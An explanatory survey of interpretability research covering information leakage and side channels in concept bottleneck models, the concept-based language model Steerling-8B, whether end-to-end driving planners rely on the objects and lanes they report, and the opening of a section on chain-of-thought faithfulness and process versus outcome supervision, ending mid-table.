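Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the concept loss itself. Let Z be the value that the model passes on for a concept C. The loss rewards the encoder for making C predictable from Z, which raises I(Z;C). If Z contains all the information about C, it is sufficient. Nothing in the loss penalises Z for containing other information as well, and in the worst case it could encode the entire image. For Z to be minimal too, it must contain nothing about the image X beyond the concept:

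I(Z;X|C) = 0

The "striped" score is sufficient, since it always gives the right answer about stripes, but it isn't minimal.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a third loss that pulls each value towards a fixed target. For yes-or-no concepts, the full objective amounts to

L = L_label + βL_concept + γ Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²

where z_j is the encoder's output for concept j, t_j is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets how strict the bottleneck is. The model also adds random noise to each z_j, with a standard deviation of 1. Without noise, the pull towards the target might not help much, because even the tiny gap between 0.99 and 0.97 carried a full bit. With noise, small gaps become nearly useless. If zebras sit at 3.0 and tigers at 2.9, the noisy value carries only about 0.002 bits about the species.

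To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose properties N that were relevant to the task but missing from the concepts C. They then estimated I(N;Z|C)/H(N), the share of the uncertainty about N that the values Z removed beyond what the concepts explain. The table gives this share and the accuracy on the final task for three data sets. In the first, MPI3D, the task is to name the shape of an object on a robot arm, and the concepts are poor predictors of shape. The model in the last row rounds each concept's value to yes or no before passing it on, but leakage was measured before the rounding.

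| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds leakage | Birds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |
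| Hard concepts | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |

On MPI3D, the standard model predicted every concept correctly and got nearly every shape right. Its shape accuracy fell to 24.9% when nothing could leak, so the concepts had contributed very little to the shape predictions. The remedy removed much less leakage on photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied images. Their measure also depends on trained classifiers, which may miss some of the remaining leakage.

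Hard concepts, which round each score to yes or no, are the simpler remedy. In the zebra example, both scores round to 1, which removes the extra bit. A hard concept can leak only through its mistakes, for instance if the encoder labels every tiger "not striped", and the concept loss penalises those mistakes. But rounding only keeps leaked information from the predictor. The underlying scores leaked as much as before, so they can still mislead a person who reads them, whereas the minimal model reduces the leakage in the scores themselves.

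Hard concepts lower accuracy more when the concepts describe the task poorly. The loss was very large on MPI3D, but in Park's comparison, where the concepts describe the classes much better, it was only 0.3 points on birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Some of that loss may come from discarding legitimate uncertainty. If a wing is half in shadow, a score of 0.6 for "black wing" lets the predictor rely more on the beak than a plain "yes" would.

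### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Concept labels are usually incomplete, so the image contains information about the final label that the concepts lack: I(Y;X|C) > 0. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a task will need.
2. A predictor that receives only pure concepts can't use this information, however well it is trained.
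3. User studies have found that people put accuracy ahead of interpretability, so a model that gives up much accuracy is impractical.
4. A practical model must therefore let the missing information through.
5. This does no harm if users can still correct the concepts and get better answers.

The third premise depends on who the user is. A hospital that has to justify each decision might accept a less accurate model if it could see everything the decision rested on. The fifth needs the most support, and Espinosa Zarlenga spells out what it requires. Suppose that the value for concept i has two parts, a part C̄_i that a correction changes and a residual R_i that it leaves alone. Leakage is **benign** if it meets two conditions:

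Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

Localisation: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i)

R stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i for all concepts except i. Sufficiency now means that the residuals must supply everything about the final label that the concepts lack. Localisation means that whatever concept i adds about the label is in the part that a correction changes. The "striped" score has no separate residual, so a correction erases the leaked bit.

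To encourage both conditions, training adds the loss on the final label after setting every concept to its correct value:

L_int = ℓ(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency if corrections change only the concept part and the predictor is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation. The hypothesis is that localisation occurs because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and having the predictor read a concept where the correction puts it is simpler than having the encoder store a second copy elsewhere.

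The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A leaky model trained with L_int, with a side channel of 500 unlabelled values alongside its 22 concepts, reached 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections raised the leaky model's accuracy further, but they did not raise it when the same model was trained without L_int.

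Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five. Two non-leaky models with different random starts shared 4.5, and a leaky model without L_int shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky one.

L_int worked even without a concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in an ordinary network and set them to the correct concept values during training, as if they were concept scores. Correcting these neurons then improved the network's answers, and the neurons came to reflect the concepts fairly well. The interchange intervention training of Geiger and colleagues similarly trains a network on what should happen after an edit.

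The results were less favourable for models that have only a single score per concept, which leaves nowhere else to store the leaked information. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained models of this kind were more accurate than the independent model at first, but their accuracy fell as corrections overwrote the scores.

These experiments show that a leaky model can remain correctable, but they are weaker evidence that it remains interpretable. Many small weights on the 500 unlabelled values can together outweigh five large ones, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must come mostly from information that the concepts don't show. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse two kinds of explanation. Incomplete concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to its species. But if the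 predictor receives nothing else, they do explain the model's answer, including its mistakes, and a leaky model loses this property.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int prepares a model for a user who corrects every concept. In practice a user faced with dozens or hundreds of concepts would correct a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examined what happens then, in an October study that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

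η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average loss after the corrections and R_∅ the average loss before any.

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The harm arises because correcting a concept leaves the residual unchanged. Suppose the encoder often misses the red breast of one species in poor light, and the residual has learned to compensate, so the model still names the bird correctly. If a user corrects the breast colour, the residual still compensates for the original mistake, and the answer may become wrong. The proof measures harm by squared error, which has no upper limit, and does not establish whether exact sufficiency would prevent the problem.

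For their experiments on birds, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from a list of 312. They trained leaky models on each set and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, as intended, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction.

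They therefore add a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)]

Here ℓ_S is the loss on one example after correcting the set S, i is one further concept, and the average is over randomly chosen sets and examples. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from altering the concept predictions, so it trains only the residual and the predictor. With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

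These percentages count any increase in average loss as harmful, however small, and the largest increase along the way averaged only 0.0054 with L_int and 0.0004 with both losses. But an average over many birds can hide larger damage to individual predictions, and real users would not choose concepts at random. Harm was also more common when the 50 concepts left more about the species unexplained, which is when the argument for allowing leakage is strongest.

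## What happens when information can bypass the supervised concepts?

Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky bird classifier is one of many concept-based models with a built-in side channel. The side channel makes these models more accurate, but the named concepts may then have little influence on the answer, even when the model predicts all of them correctly.

### Why designers add a side channel

Most lists of concepts are incomplete. Dogs and cats both have a head and a tail, so a predictor that receives only "head" and "tail" can't tell them apart. Hard concepts make this worse because they also block leaked information that would have helped. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) keeps hard concepts and adds a separate route for the missing information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues,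 2024) describes this route as extra connections that pass additional values to the label predictor. The model becomes more accurate, but its concepts explain less of each prediction, and correcting them has less effect.

A side channel at least gives the extra information a separate path. Researchers can switch that path off and see what changes, but they can't easily separate a concept score from other information that leaks through it.

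A side channel can also help when the concepts are complete. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give an example with two yes-or-no concepts whose XOR is the right answer. No linear predictor gets all four combinations right from the concepts alone. But the network that processes the image can compute "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first", and send both through the side channel. The linear predictor then outputs yes if either is true. The side channel lets part of the calculation move into the image network, where nobody can read it, even though it adds no information that the concepts lack.

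A neural predictor could compute the XOR from the concepts alone, but it is hard to inspect. A linear predictor is easy to inspect but cannot do this, so it has to rely more on the side channel. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which a single side-channel value already encodes the answer and the linear layer simply passes it on. The layer is then easy to follow, but it explains nothing about how the model reached the answer.

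Some side channels look more readable than this. In the Deep Concept Reasoner, the side channel generates a logical rule for each input, and the predictor applies the rule to the concepts. If all five concepts are present, the rules "yes if all five are present" and "always yes" give the same answer. But the second rule doesn't depend on the concepts, so the network that generated the rule determines the answer.

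### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra describe all these models with one formula:

p(y|x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

Here x is the input, c the concepts, z the value of the side channel and y the answer. To switch the side channel off, they replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so that x can affect the answer only through the concepts. The **Sidechannel Independence Score** is the share of inputs whose predicted answer stays the same after this replacement:

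SIS = (1/n) Σ_x 1[y_x = ȳ_x]

where y_x is the normal answer, ȳ_x is the answer with the side channel off, and the bracket counts 1 if they match. In the XOR example, the linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right without its side channel. If the combinations are equally common and the full model always answers correctly, its score can't exceed 75%.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a score measured on n independent examples is likely to be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

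√(ln 40 / 2n)

For 1,000 examples this is about 4.3 percentage points, so a measured score of 60% means a true score between roughly 56% and 64%.

Havasi and colleagues had proposed a different measure, the completeness score I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), which is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. In the XOR example it is 1 because the concepts determine the answer, even though the linear model needs its side channel. The completeness score measures what the concepts could explain, while the Sidechannel Independence Score measures what the model can predict from them without the side channel.

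A model can also score highly without using its concepts at all. If 95% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always predicts "no" when its side channel is off will score about 95%. Debot and Marra allowed for this in a task with many outputs that are mostly "no" by counting a match only when all the outputs agreed.

### Models use the side channel even when they don't need it

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on two tasks. In one, the model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is male, young or attractive, using concepts such as blond hair, which don't fully determine the answer. In the other, it adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits. All the models used hard concepts, so that leakage through the concept scores wouldn't confound the results.

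Models trained only for accuracy scored low on both tasks. This included models with neural predictors on the addition task, which could have computed the sum from the digits alone, but nothing in their loss discouraged them from using the side channel.

Some of this apparent dependence may come from the test itself. When a model's side channel was a list of continuous values, Debot and Marra replaced those values with their averages over the training data. As with other deletion tests, an answer might change only because the network never received such an input in training.

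To discourage the use of the side channel, they add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_label + αL_concept + βD(p, p̄)

D measures the distance between the predictions with the side channel on (p) and off (p̄). One choice is the total variation distance, which is 0.3 if the model gives "young" a probability of 0.9 with the side channel and 0.6 without it. The network also learns the constant that replaces the side channel, so the replacement is no longer an unfamiliar input.

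On the addition task, neural predictors trained with the penalty were highly accurate and hardly used the side channel. Linear predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A model that applies learned logical rules initially had the same trade-off, although such rules can in principle express addition. When Debot and Marra supplied rules taken from decision trees, the model became nearly perfect on both measures.

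On the face images, more independence generally meant less accuracy, but the first gains in independence reduced accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear model was right 84.94% of the time without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the model's largest weights for "young" were on unnamed side-channel values, but with it the largest were on concepts such as grey hair.

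The penalty also made corrections to the concepts more effective. However, Debot and Marra warn that successful corrections are not evidence that the side channel matters little. A model can respond strongly to its concepts and still get much of its information elsewhere, as Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier does.

### Steerling-8B

The largest model of this kind generates text. Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they trained it on text that an automated system had labelled with 33,732 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. A concept module sits between the transformer and the output head, and splits each hidden state h into three parts:

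h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of learned vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the model detects that concept. The second, û, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 unlabeled "discovered" concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains.

The labels state only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage of roughly 150 tokens. If k_t is the model's probability that the concept is present at token t, the probability for the whole passage is

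1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

and the concept loss compares this with the label. A passage of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Two further losses train the discovered concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out and to avoid duplicating them. All three auxiliary losses have the same weight as the loss on the text itself.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, used an earlier design with no residual. They passed only k̂ + û to the output head and wrote that every prediction must therefore go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the residual because the model without it did worse. Its loss on new text was clearly higher throughout training, and its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short passage levelled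 off at about 31%, compared with about 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing.

### Exact attribution without a bottleneck

The output head is linear, so the score for each possible next word is also a sum of three parts:

ℓ = k̂·w + û·w + ε·w

where w is the vector for that word. One can break down the first two parts further, concept by concept, with no approximation.

But the sum is exact only because the residual makes up any difference. Suppose a word's score is 5, with 1 from named concepts, 2.5 from discovered concepts and 1.5 from the residual. If the detector for named concepts broke and their contribution jumped to 10, the residual would become −7.5 and the total would still be 5. Removing the whole module at run time and sending h straight to the output head would give the same predictions. The module blocks no information, so it isn't a bottleneck in the sense of a concept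 bottleneck model.

Any pressure to use the concepts has to come from training. Dropout weakens the residual at random, and in some training steps the correct labels replace the detected concepts. One experiment suggests that the ability to predict text depends little on what the named concepts mean. When Madsen and colleagues reduced the use of correct labels to zero during the pretraining of a smaller model, its language performance was unaffected. But another language model rated the match between its concept vectors and their names at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of 3.7.

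### Five conditions for a faithful attribution

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions that training should ensure before anyone trusts an attribution:

1. **Nativeness:** the concept values are part of the calculation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the attribution correctly predicts how the output changes when someone edits a concept, within a stated tolerance.
3. **Validity:** the training included edits of that kind.
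4. **Interpretation:** each concept's description correctly states what its value encodes.
5. **Coverage:** the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest.

Steerling-8B meets the first two largely through arithmetic. If a concept adds 1 to a word's score, setting it to zero lowers the score by exactly 1, as long as the residual keeps its old value. Recalculating the residual would cancel the edit. Nativeness is more doubtful, because the model can produce the same output without the module.

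Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers, but making this intervention valid required extra training. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they were added, because pretraining had not included such edits. They then briefly trained the model on text with concepts added in this way. On scales from 0 to 2, the intended concept's presence in the output rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, although other changes to the training also contributed.

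For interpretation, they check which words each concept vector makes more likely. A vector named "sports" should favour sporting words. They acknowledge that this can't rule out leakage, since a "sports" value could also encode gender. The arithmetic would still predict the effect of editing that value, but the name "sports" would be incomplete. The discovered concepts have no names to check, so Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies them afterwards from the words their vectors favour.

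### What changes with scale

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computation. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose transformer has 10 million parameters, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The drop in predictive accuracy from adding the module did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, all trained with at least twice the computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%.

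Larger models detected the named concepts more accurately and separated them better from the discovered ones. More training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger hidden state has room for more concepts, while more data clarifies what each one means.

In Steerling-8B, the measured overlap between named and discovered concepts was 1.55, where lower is better. A formula based on total computation had predicted 2.16, and Guide Labs presents the result as better than expected. But a second formula, which treats model size and data separately and fitted the small models more closely, had predicted 0.62.

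| Measure | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction from named and discovered concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concepts and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

### How much of the prediction runs through named concepts?

The first row of the table measures coverage. It compares the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring their signs:

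(|k̂·w| + |û·w|) / (|k̂·w| + |û·w| + |ε·w|)

In the example with contributions of 1, 2.5 and 1.5, the named and discovered concepts together account for 70% of the total, but the named concepts alone account for only 20%. The published figure of 89.3% also combines the two kinds, so it is only an upper limit on the share that runs through the named concepts.

A large contribution also isn't necessarily meaningful. With the broken detector, the contributions are 10, 2.5 and −7.5, and the share is still 62.5%, because contributions that cancel each other count in full.

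In a more direct test, Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and its results on several benchmarks changed only slightly. This seems to conflict with the poor results of the smaller model trained without a residual, but the residual may matter more during training than afterwards. It gives the transformer a direct path for the gradient, much as a skip connection does, while the concept detectors are still unreliable.

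The removal test left the discovered concepts in place, but they have no labels, so they are a side channel too. Computing a Sidechannel Independence Score for Steerling-8B would require replacing both the residual and the discovered concepts with constants, then counting how often the model still predicts the same word.

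## Do self-driving networks plan from the objects and lanes they report?

In a jointly trained driving network, the planner, which chooses the path, can use information other than the cars and lanes the network displays. Most such networks first turn camera images into bird's-eye-view features, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds a list of numbers about one patch of the scene. Auxiliary losses train the network to use these features to detect objects, map lanes and predict how other road users will move. The network's designers decide which of these results the planner receives, and in what form.

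In some designs, side heads predict the objects and lanes, and the planner never receives those predictions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, put the network NEAT in this group. LAV also trains detection, mapping and motion prediction, but they class it with systems that carry out these tasks as explicit steps towards a plan. Their own system, UniAD, arranges the tasks in sequence and passes feature vectors from one to the next. Other systems give the planner, or a separate checker, structured output that people can read, such as boxes around cars or a map of occupied space.

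### UniAD's stages

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organised all the earlier tasks around the final plan. After computing the bird's-eye-view features, it works in five stages:

1. **Tracking** produces a vector for each road user and follows it from frame to frame.
2. **Mapping** produces vectors for lanes, dividers and crossings. A loss trains every layer of this stage, but only the last layer's vectors go on to the next stage.
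3. **Motion forecasting** combines both sets of vectors and predicts several possible paths for each road user. One extra vector represents the car itself.
4. **Occupancy prediction** estimates which parts of the grid other road users will occupy at each future moment.
5. **Planning** combines the car's own vector with a command (left, right or straight on), reads the bird's-eye-view features again, and outputs a path.

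At run time, UniAD then adjusts the planned path τ̂ by looking for the path τ that minimises

λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σ_t D(τ_t, O_t)

where O_t is the predicted map of occupied space at time t, and D is larger the closer the path comes to that space. The first term keeps the path near the original plan. In this last step, a readable output directly changes where the car goes. Before it, the planner can use anything that the vectors and the grid contain.

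Hu and colleagues report a case where the network planned a reasonable path even though it had missed some objects or badly misjudged their direction. They present this as a strength, since later stages can recover from earlier mistakes. It also suggests that the path depended on more than the objects the network reported.

Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different sets of tasks to find out which tasks help planning. They used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds. A collision means the planned path would have hit another road user.

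| Tasks | Error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, as separate heads | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| All in sequence except occupancy | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All in sequence | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The extra tasks helped only when the planner received their results. Adding occupancy prediction hardly changed the error but greatly reduced collisions. Some of that reduction may come from the run-time adjustment, which needs the occupancy map. In a separate test, the adjustment lowered the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% but raised the error from 1.07 to 1.15 metres. Each row of the table describes a separately trained network, so the results can't show how much a finished planner relies on any one detection.

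### PARA-Drive and the removable heads

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) removed connections from UniAD to find out which ones it needs. Removing both the link from mapping to motion forecasting and the run-time adjustment reduced the error from 0.83 to 0.53 metres under their own scoring rules. They then removed the planner's access to the bird's-eye-view features and gave it the results of one earlier task at a time, either as a readable output or as feature vectors.

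| Task | Error with readable output | Error with vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Motion forecasting | 1.10 m | 0.54 m |
| Mapping | 1.59 m | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy prediction | 3.26 m | 0.78 m |

With the command alone, the error was 4.66 metres. So the boxes and maps contain useful information, but the vectors they are computed from contain much more. Some of the difference may come from the car's own speed, which a network can work out from successive images but which boxes around other cars don't include.

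PARA-Drive drops all links between tasks. Its planner receives only the bird's-eye-view features and data about the car, such as the driving command. Mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction run in parallel with the planner as auxiliary heads.

Training with these heads greatly affects planning. When Weng and colleagues left out occupancy prediction, the error rose from 0.57 to 0.82 metres and the off-road rate of the planned paths rose from 0.3% to 4.2%. Leaving out mapping slightly lowered the error, but the share of planned points in the wrong lane rose from 1.2% to 3.0%. This benefit from side heads contradicts UniAD's result for separate heads, and it isn't clear why.

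After training, an operator can switch the heads off or run them less often. With the heads off, PARA-Drive runs 2.8 times as fast as UniAD. The plan stays the same because the planner takes no input from the heads, including the displayed objects. Like the laboratory results in Caruana's pneumonia network, the heads affect the main task only during training.

Weng and colleagues say that this design doesn't compromise interpretability, since the heads remain available for displays and safety checks. But as with any side head, the display may show a cyclist that had no effect on the planned path.

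### Why open-loop scores are weak evidence

All the results so far come from open-loop tests. A program replays a recorded drive, the network proposes a path, and that path is scored against the one the human driver took. The car never follows the proposed path, so small mistakes can't build up and other drivers can't react to them.

On nuScenes, a network can score well in such a test without camera images. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and command. Its error was 0.35 metres. The errors of UniAD and VAD, another network that passes on feature vectors, were 0.46 and 0.37 metres when their planners also received the car's state. An earlier network without cameras, AD-MLP, had used the car's past path as well. About 74% of nuScenes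 is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually enough.

Li and colleagues also changed VAD's inputs. Blank images reduced its object detection score from 45.5 to zero but raised the planning error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images unchanged raised the error to 3.19 metres. The planner evidently relied far more on the car's speed than on the objects VAD reported.

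It still made some use of the images. With blank images, collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the planned path crossed the road edge 3.7% of the time, up from 2.5%. Straight roads dominate the average error, which hides the moments when perception matters. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to a simple planner of their own, collisions fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches.

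The collision figures also contain measurement error. Weng and colleagues found that under UniAD's scoring rules, the human driver's recorded path counted as a collision 0.38% of the time, because the rules used a coarse grid and ignored which way the car was facing. That error is about as large as UniAD's whole improvement over planning alone, which lowered the collision rate from 0.77% to 0.43%.

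Weng and colleagues still defend open-loop tests if the scenes are hard enough. On 686 moments that involved turns or lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94%, against 0.05% for a version of PARA-Drive that also received the car's state. Harder scenes expose a planner that can't see its surroundings, but open-loop tests still don't measure whether a car can recover from its own mistakes.

### Perceived lanes as targets for the planner

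A closed-loop test lets the car follow its plan, usually in a simulator, so each decision changes what the car encounters next. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 simulated routes. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without a collision or traffic offence.

Their method, PGS, uses the perception outputs to supervise the planner. A planner that only imitates human drivers also learns from their quirks, such as drifting slightly to one side of a lane. PGS adds three losses to counter this:

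- The network has to choose the right lane among those it has detected nearby. The target is the lane whose centreline is closest to the end of the human driver's path.
- The path has to follow that lane. Each point of the human path moves to the nearest point on the detected centreline if one is close enough, and the altered path becomes the planner's target.
- The path has to stay clear of other road users. If the car's future box overlaps the predicted box of another object at time t, the loss includes max(0, β − d_t), where d_t is the distance between them and β is a safety margin.

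The table compares PGS with earlier networks on the same benchmark.

| Network | Open-loop error | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 3.64 m | 0.0% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 15.0% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 16.4% |
| PGS | 0.77 m | 48.6% |

PGS succeeded three times as often as UniAD, although its open-loop error was slightly larger. AD-MLP did badly on both measures, so the easy recordings in nuScenes must explain much of its good scores there. PGS drove less smoothly than the others, with a comfort score of 12 compared with 46 for VAD.

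Huang and colleagues added the losses one at a time and measured success in merging and overtaking. The average success rate rose from 14.9% with imitation alone to 25.4% with the centreline loss, 34.1% with lane choice and 54.2% with the collision loss. A version trained without the imitation loss had an open-loop error of 2.89 metres but still succeeded 33.4% of the time, more than twice as often as the imitation-only version.

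PGS ties the plan to the reported lanes more closely than PARA-Drive does. At run time, the positions of the detected centrelines determine which lanes the planner can choose from, although the planner receives those lanes as feature vectors. The link to reported objects is looser, because the collision loss acts only in training. The success rates can't be used to tell whether the trained planner would brake for a particular car it reports. Testing that would require removing the car from the intermediate results and checking whether the path changes. PGS also depends on good perception, since a misplaced centreline gives the planner a wrong target.

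### Why developers keep objects and lanes

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a model whose parts exchange learned vectors, with gradients flowing through the whole system in training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these to validate the driving model's output while the car is driving, to run realistic simulations efficiently, and to provide verifiable feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning. Later parts of the model receive both the objects and the vectors, but Waymo doesn't say how much the planned path depends on each.

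None of these uses requires the planner to rely on the reported objects. A checker can reject a path that would hit a detected cyclist even if the planner never used that detection, as long as the detection is accurate. But if the checker gets its objects from the same network as the planner, both may miss the same cyclist.

A checker also has to test for more than one kind of danger. Li and colleagues found that UniAD's run-time adjustment reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of road-edge crossings from 1.7% to 7.8%. The adjustment steered around obstacles without accounting for the road's edges.

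Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a broader check, in which a separate onboard AI system tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo argues that a network which turns pixels directly into steering commands risks failures that nobody can explain. It also says that replaying recordings isn't enough for testing, because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car.

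Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards the company recommends favour its own long head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that both companies train their driving models end to end, so joint training itself is not in dispute.

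Developers also use intermediate outputs to diagnose mistakes. If a car runs a red light, Aurora checks whether its system failed to detect the signal, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver or made a bad decision. Waabi's *Redefining safety* calls the company's end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable" without explaining what makes it so.

Motional has tried to make a driving network act on the reasons it displays. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes CW-Net, which the company developed with researchers at MIT. Its final decision stage acts only on named concepts such as "Close to Cyclist", much like a concept bottleneck model. In benchmarks, its driving performance was within 1% of leading systems. Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful, but a concept's score could still carry information beyond what its name describes.

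The team tested CW-Net with an experimental planner in a real car, with a safety driver at the wheel. Once, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, even after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

In another test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped correctly, but the concepts showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. The safety driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that a separate safety backup had been braking the car.

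## Does a language model's answer depend on its written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users may assume it is the reason for the answer. Like the transcript in a speech model that transcribes before it translates, the chain of thought is a fed-back prediction, not a bottleneck. When the model produces its answer, it also has access to the question and the hidden states at every earlier position.

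Those hidden states can hold results that never appear in the text, but the model can build on them only for a limited number of steps. In a standard transformer, the output of layer 10 can affect later tokens only from layer 11 upwards. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. If a problem takes 100 steps, and each step needs the previous result and its own layer, a 60-layer model has to write something down along the way unless it finds a shorter method.

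### Supervising the steps or only the answer

Suppose a problem asks how many pens a shop has left if it starts with three boxes of four and sells two pens. A model writes "3 × 4 = 14", then "14 − 4 = 10", and answers 10, which is right because the two mistakes cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards this solution because it checks only the final answer, while process supervision checks each step and marks the solution wrong from the first line.

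*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the outcome-based version, the researchers started with five worked examples in the model's prompt, then repeatedly trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, they trained it to imitate about 7,100 worked solutions written by people.

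The team also trained reward models, separate networks that score a solution after each step t. They came in two kinds, which estimate different probabilities:

- **Outcome reward model:** P(the final answer will be right | steps 1 to t)
- **Process reward model:** P(steps 1 to t are all correct)

The first kind needs only final answers as labels. For the second, annotators marked the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. At test time, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly answered problems where annotators found a faulty step in the solution.

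| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
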